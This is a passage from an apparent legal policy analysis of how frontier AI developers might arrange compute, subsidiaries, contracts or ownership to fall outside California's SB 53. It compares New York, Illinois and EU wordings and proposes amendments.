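California's Attorney General can sue a San Francisco developer over its work anywhere, so a developer that wants to stay in San Francisco and avoid SB 53 has to arrange its work so that the act imposes no duty on it. It could try to do this by moving its compute, having another company train the model, giving the training to a foreign subsidiary, withholding the model from the public or just from Californians, or dividing its training or ownership to stay under the act's thresholds. If it also moved its headquarters and managers, it would be in the same position as the Austin developer discussed earlier.

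The tests below start from a San Francisco developer that earns more than $500 million a year and trains a model using 5 × 10^26 operations. Before it changes anything, every duty in the act applies to it.

### Moving the compute

Moving its chips to Texas or Norway does not remove any of the conditions that bring a developer under SB 53. The developer could argue that California's rules don't reach breaches that happen only at the data center, but the only California duties it would certainly escape are those that apply to buildings.

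The new location can also bring new duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, will cover models developed even partly in New York, probably including any that Anthropic trains at its Lake Mariner site. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

This change costs nothing for a developer that already rents compute in Texas. Building a gigawatt of new capacity costs about $38 billion, or 38,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty. Sending the chips to some countries would also require an American export license. Developers do train outside California, but there is no public evidence that any of them left to avoid SB 53.

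### Having another company train the model

Suppose the developer pays a Texas contractor to do the training. The contractor becomes a frontier developer because it trained the model. The original developer probably remains one too, because it "initiated the training" when it chose the data and the size of the run and told the contractor to start. To avoid being covered, it would have to buy a model that the contractor had independently designed and decided to train, which would leave the original developer with little say over its most important product.

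A joint venture offers developers more room to fall outside the rules. If two developers set up a company whose own managers decide what to train, that company, not its owners, is the frontier developer. If neither owner controls it, their revenue doesn't count toward the $500 million threshold. A venture with no sales would then need no safety framework and could not receive a civil penalty under the act.

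If the owners don't control the venture, their revenue stays out of the total, but each owner is then a third party. The venture therefore deploys the model when it hands it to an owner to sell, and must publish a transparency report. If the owners argue that the handover was internal because they control the venture, their revenue counts toward the total.

Either arrangement would require the developer to hand its data, methods and weights to another company, and a joint venture would probably need the developer's best researchers too. No developer appears to have used either arrangement to escape SB 53. Renting chips from Oracle or Amazon is different because the developer's own engineers still run the training.

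### Making a foreign subsidiary the developer

If a London subsidiary trains the model and its own executives make the decisions, the wording of SB 53 still covers it as a large frontier developer. But the people who should write the framework, assess the risks and report incidents all work in London. Without a connection to California, the subsidiary may be beyond the power of the state's courts.

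This is the only one of the five changes that could put most of SB 53's duties out of California's reach while the headquarters stays in the state. If Californians can use the model, the state still has a reasonable claim to a release report, and AB 2013 still requires documentation of the training data. The Unfair Competition Law would also still apply to what the parent tells the public about safety.

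This arrangement would require the parent to give up control over training. If its executives in San Francisco keep choosing the size and timing of training runs, the state can argue that the parent initiated the training and owes every duty itself. Few boards would want managers abroad to make those choices alone. The group would also have to move researchers or hire new ones, and comply with the subsidiary's local law.

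Google already has a large laboratory in London, but in 2023 it merged that laboratory with a mainly Californian team, which is the opposite of what a company trying to escape California's rules would have done.

### Keeping a model in-house or blocking Californians

A developer that never releases its model does not have to publish a transparency report or AB 2013 documentation. It still has to follow its framework, summarize the risks from internal use for the state, report incidents, avoid false statements and let safety staff raise concerns. It also gives up the revenue from selling the model.

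It could recover some of that revenue through distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A distilled model usually has its own training run, so the larger model's operations probably don't count toward its total under SB 53. Our developer could keep its 5 × 10^26 model in-house, train an imitation with 5 × 10^25 operations and sell that without a report. New York's original act covered distilled models, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers also distill models because small ones are cheaper to run, so selling one is not evidence of avoidance.

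Blocking Californian users achieves less. AB 2013 would no longer apply, but a San Francisco company with customers elsewhere would still owe the release report that SB 53 requires. Blocking helps a London subsidiary more, because it removes California's best remaining argument that the subsidiary owes that report. If a group made both changes, California would have very little basis for applying either law.

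No developer is known to have withheld a model from Californians to avoid the state's rules, but a similar case shows that it could happen. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation there. The EU has more than ten times California's population. However, Meta gave those models away, so it lost less revenue than a company that sells subscriptions would.

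### Dividing the training or the ownership

Dividing a training run among companies could keep a developer outside the rules only if a court counts each company's operations separately, and SB 53 is unclear on this point. Our developer would need at least five companies, each passing a partly trained model to the next. Such a sequence would probably need a planner, whom the state could treat as the developer.

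A developer could instead try to avoid the revenue test by dividing its ownership. Suppose it moves its laboratory into a new company in January 2027 and sells 20% of that company to each of five investors, none of whom has control. Because the new company had no revenue in 2026, it does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, even if it earns $5 billion in 2027, unless a court treats it as a continuation of the old company. Until then it has only the duties of an ordinary frontier developer. It needs no framework or risk summaries and faces no civil penalties under the act.

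The original owners would give up control of the laboratory in exchange for one year of lighter duties, which would make little sense for a company with large sales of its own. The arrangement would suit a research company with rich minority investors and no products, but such a company may have that structure only because it is young. Again, there is no public example of a developer doing this to avoid the act.

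### Telling avoidance from ordinary business

Some decisions to locate outside California came too early to be attempts to avoid SB 53. Google and Meta listed no data centers in the state in 2022, three years before Newsom signed the bill. Most of the building in Texas is due to cheap power and quick grid connections, and much of the hiring in London is due to researchers wanting to live there.

A change would look more like avoidance if it cost money, brought no electricity, staff or customers, and altered the exact fact that a duty depends on. For example, a developer might keep its engineers in San Francisco but have a newly created London board approve every training run. The nearest known case is SpaceXAI's use of gas turbines in Mississippi to power its Memphis site, but moving a power plant does change which permits it needs.

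Developers also have little reason to go to such trouble over SB 53, whose duties are largely paperwork and whose penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. They would gain far more by escaping a rule that could halt a training run, because idle chips are so expensive. Legislators considering such a rule should therefore not rely on the lack of avoidance so far.

### How other legislatures wrote their limits

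New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amended act copies most of SB 53 but applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State".

If California adopted the same clause with its own name substituted, our developer would be covered wherever its chips were, because its San Francisco engineers do part of the development. Keeping the model in-house would not exempt the developer, because staff in San Francisco would still be operating the model. A London subsidiary's model would fall under the act if Californians could use it or if colleagues in California had helped develop it.

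MultiState suggests that the clause could help New York defend its act under the dormant Commerce Clause. It probably would, because it excludes developers with no connection to the state. But the word "operating" is broad. If a Paris laboratory publishes a model's weights and a student in Buffalo runs the model at home, the model is operating in New York, even if the laboratory has never dealt with anyone there. The clause also limits which models the act covers, but not where a violation has to happen. If New York claimed that a covered model's developer broke the act by ignoring its framework in Norway, a court could still object.

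New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and anyone who did in the past five years. It must renew the statement every two years and whenever the model changes owners. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). If California required a similar filing, it would learn when a developer transferred its model to a joint venture or a subsidiary. It would learn little about a company that had divided its ownership so that it no longer counted as large, because only large developers would have to file.

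Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The version that the Illinois Senate passed, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does not tie the safety duties to a location. Only the duty to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee depends on activity "in this State".

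Copying that pattern would not extend California's reach and could weaken its legal position. In the salmon company's case, Sloss counted a similar mix of limited and unlimited sections as evidence that the compensation law stopped at the border. The state could still argue that legislators who limited one section to California deliberately left the others unlimited. Copying Illinois's audit requirement would be more useful. From 2028, auditors there must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, which could include training logs from Texas or London.

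The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, reads the California, New York and Illinois laws as each covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state. This reading fits New York's clause. But coverage under SB 53 and Illinois's safety duties does not depend on having users in the state, so for those laws the firm is predicting what a court would accept more than describing the text.

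The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is. The company responsible, called the provider, can be one that had somebody else develop the model and then markets it under its own name. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings heavier duties, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total, regardless of the company's revenue.

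With that wording, California's rules would cover a developer that hired a contractor, and a developer could not avoid them by dividing the ownership. Dividing the training would not help either, because compute is totaled for each model, not each company. The constitutional risk would be low, since the rule would resemble Proposition 12's condition on pork sales. But California would lose most of its authority over models that developers use only internally, and over a San Francisco company that sells only abroad.

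The table shows how each wording would treat our developer if California adopted it. We keep the state's threshold of 10^26 operations throughout, and its $500 million threshold for every wording except the EU's.

| Change | SB 53 now | New York's wording | Illinois's wording | EU's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the compute | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught if sold in California |
| Use a contractor | Probably caught | Probably caught | Probably caught | Caught if sold in California under the developer's name |
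| Use an independent joint venture | Venture covered, with lighter duties | Same | Same | Seller covered in full |
| Move training and decisions to a foreign subsidiary | Doubtful | Caught if used in California | Doubtful | Caught if sold in California |
| Keep the model in-house | Caught, except for the release report | Same | Same | Mostly escapes |
| Block Californian users | Caught | Caught | Caught | Escapes |
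| Divide the training | Uncertain | Uncertain, but easier for the state | Uncertain, but easier for the state | Caught if sold in California |
| Divide the ownership | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | No effect |
| Added legal risk | None; courts must infer the limits | Low, except where others bring the model into the state | A court may infer a narrow reach | Low |

The state's case against companies that split training between them is easier in New York and Illinois, because both define a "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert". Under that definition, companies that plan a run together could count as one developer.

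### Closing the remaining gaps

California could combine the New York and EU approaches. An amended SB 53 might cover any developer that directs the training of a frontier model, or manages its safety, from an office in California, and any developer that makes one available to Californians. Each condition requires a real connection to the state, and together they would cover a San Francisco company that blocks Californian users and a London subsidiary that serves them. They would not cover a subsidiary that makes its own decisions abroad and keeps its model away from Californians, but California has little power over such a company however the law is worded.

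The thresholds need a separate fix. New York's original act allowed regulators to look past a corporate structure that a company had set up in bad faith, according to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*. The section on violations in the 2026 replacement has no such clause. A clause like that would be hard to use because nearly every change discussed here can have an ordinary business reason. Counting all the operations that affiliates and contractors perform for a developer, whatever the reason for the arrangement, would be simpler.

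The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate the large companies that develop AI models, as governments do in banking and insurance, instead of setting thresholds for the models, partly because computing-power thresholds can quickly go out of date. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If a duty depended on how much a corporate group spent on AI research, payments to contractors would count and splitting a training run wouldn't avoid the duty, but dividing the group's ownership still might.

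Wider coverage would attract constitutional challenges. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues that state AI proposals impose costs outside the state that substantially outweigh their benefits inside it. Like Frazier's, this objection has less force against duties to write and publish documents. *Regulating the Frontier*, by John Bailey of AEI, defends such transparency mandates as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

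### Putting duties on data center operators

SB 1047 would have required data center operators, which can observe and stop a training run directly, to check their customers and be able to shut down their computing. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, still thinks Newsom should have signed it.

California is badly placed to impose such duties. Duties limited to machines in the state would cover few large sites, because developers have put their biggest clusters elsewhere, and would give builders another reason to build in Nevada instead. If the duties also covered machines in other states, California would be telling Oracle how to run its computers in Abilene, Texas, which comes close to the control over out-of-state waste disposal that the Ninth Circuit rejected in the Daniels case.

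Legislators could instead cover operators with a California headquarters, wherever their machines are. That would include SpaceXAI, which rents computing to Anthropic, but not Oracle or Amazon. Anthropic could avoid the rule by renting more from Amazon, so California would penalize its own companies without learning much more about training.

A more promising option is to regulate the developer's rental contract. California could require any developer that directs training from the state to rent only from operators that agree to keep usage logs, and to hand over the logs and stop the developer's jobs on request. The developer would sign the contract in San Francisco, and an operator in Texas could turn the business down, much as a pork farmer can decide not to sell in California. The duty would still apply if the developer moved to another data center, but it would not bind a London subsidiary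 that signed its own contracts. The requirement would burden developers most when chips are scarce, since operators could charge more for accepting the terms or rent to somebody else.

### OpenAI's proposal to amend SB 53

OpenAI asked California in an August 2026 LinkedIn post to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the request on August 25, six days before the legislative session ended. OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models during training if the amendment failed, according to The Next Web. There is no sign that legislators passed the amendment, and in November the governor's office was still only recommending independent testing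 during training.

OpenAI backed four other California AI bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Those two are probably SB 813 and AB 1405, which WilmerHale lists among the session's new laws. Together they create a state-recognized system for auditing AI. Auditors may eventually help California learn what happens at distant sites, but the system does not by itself change which developers SB 53 covers.

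OpenAI's amendment, which didn't specify a location, would not have changed that either. It would have made keeping a model in-house a less useful way to avoid scrutiny, because the duty would have started before any release.

It might even have made the act harder to apply to a San Francisco developer with chips in Texas. Most violations of SB 53 today happen where the responsible staff work, but a failure to monitor a training run could arguably happen at the data center. The developer could then use Oracle's defense from the overtime case. Legislators could avoid this by requiring the developer to design, staff and supervise the monitoring, which its safety team would do in San Francisco.
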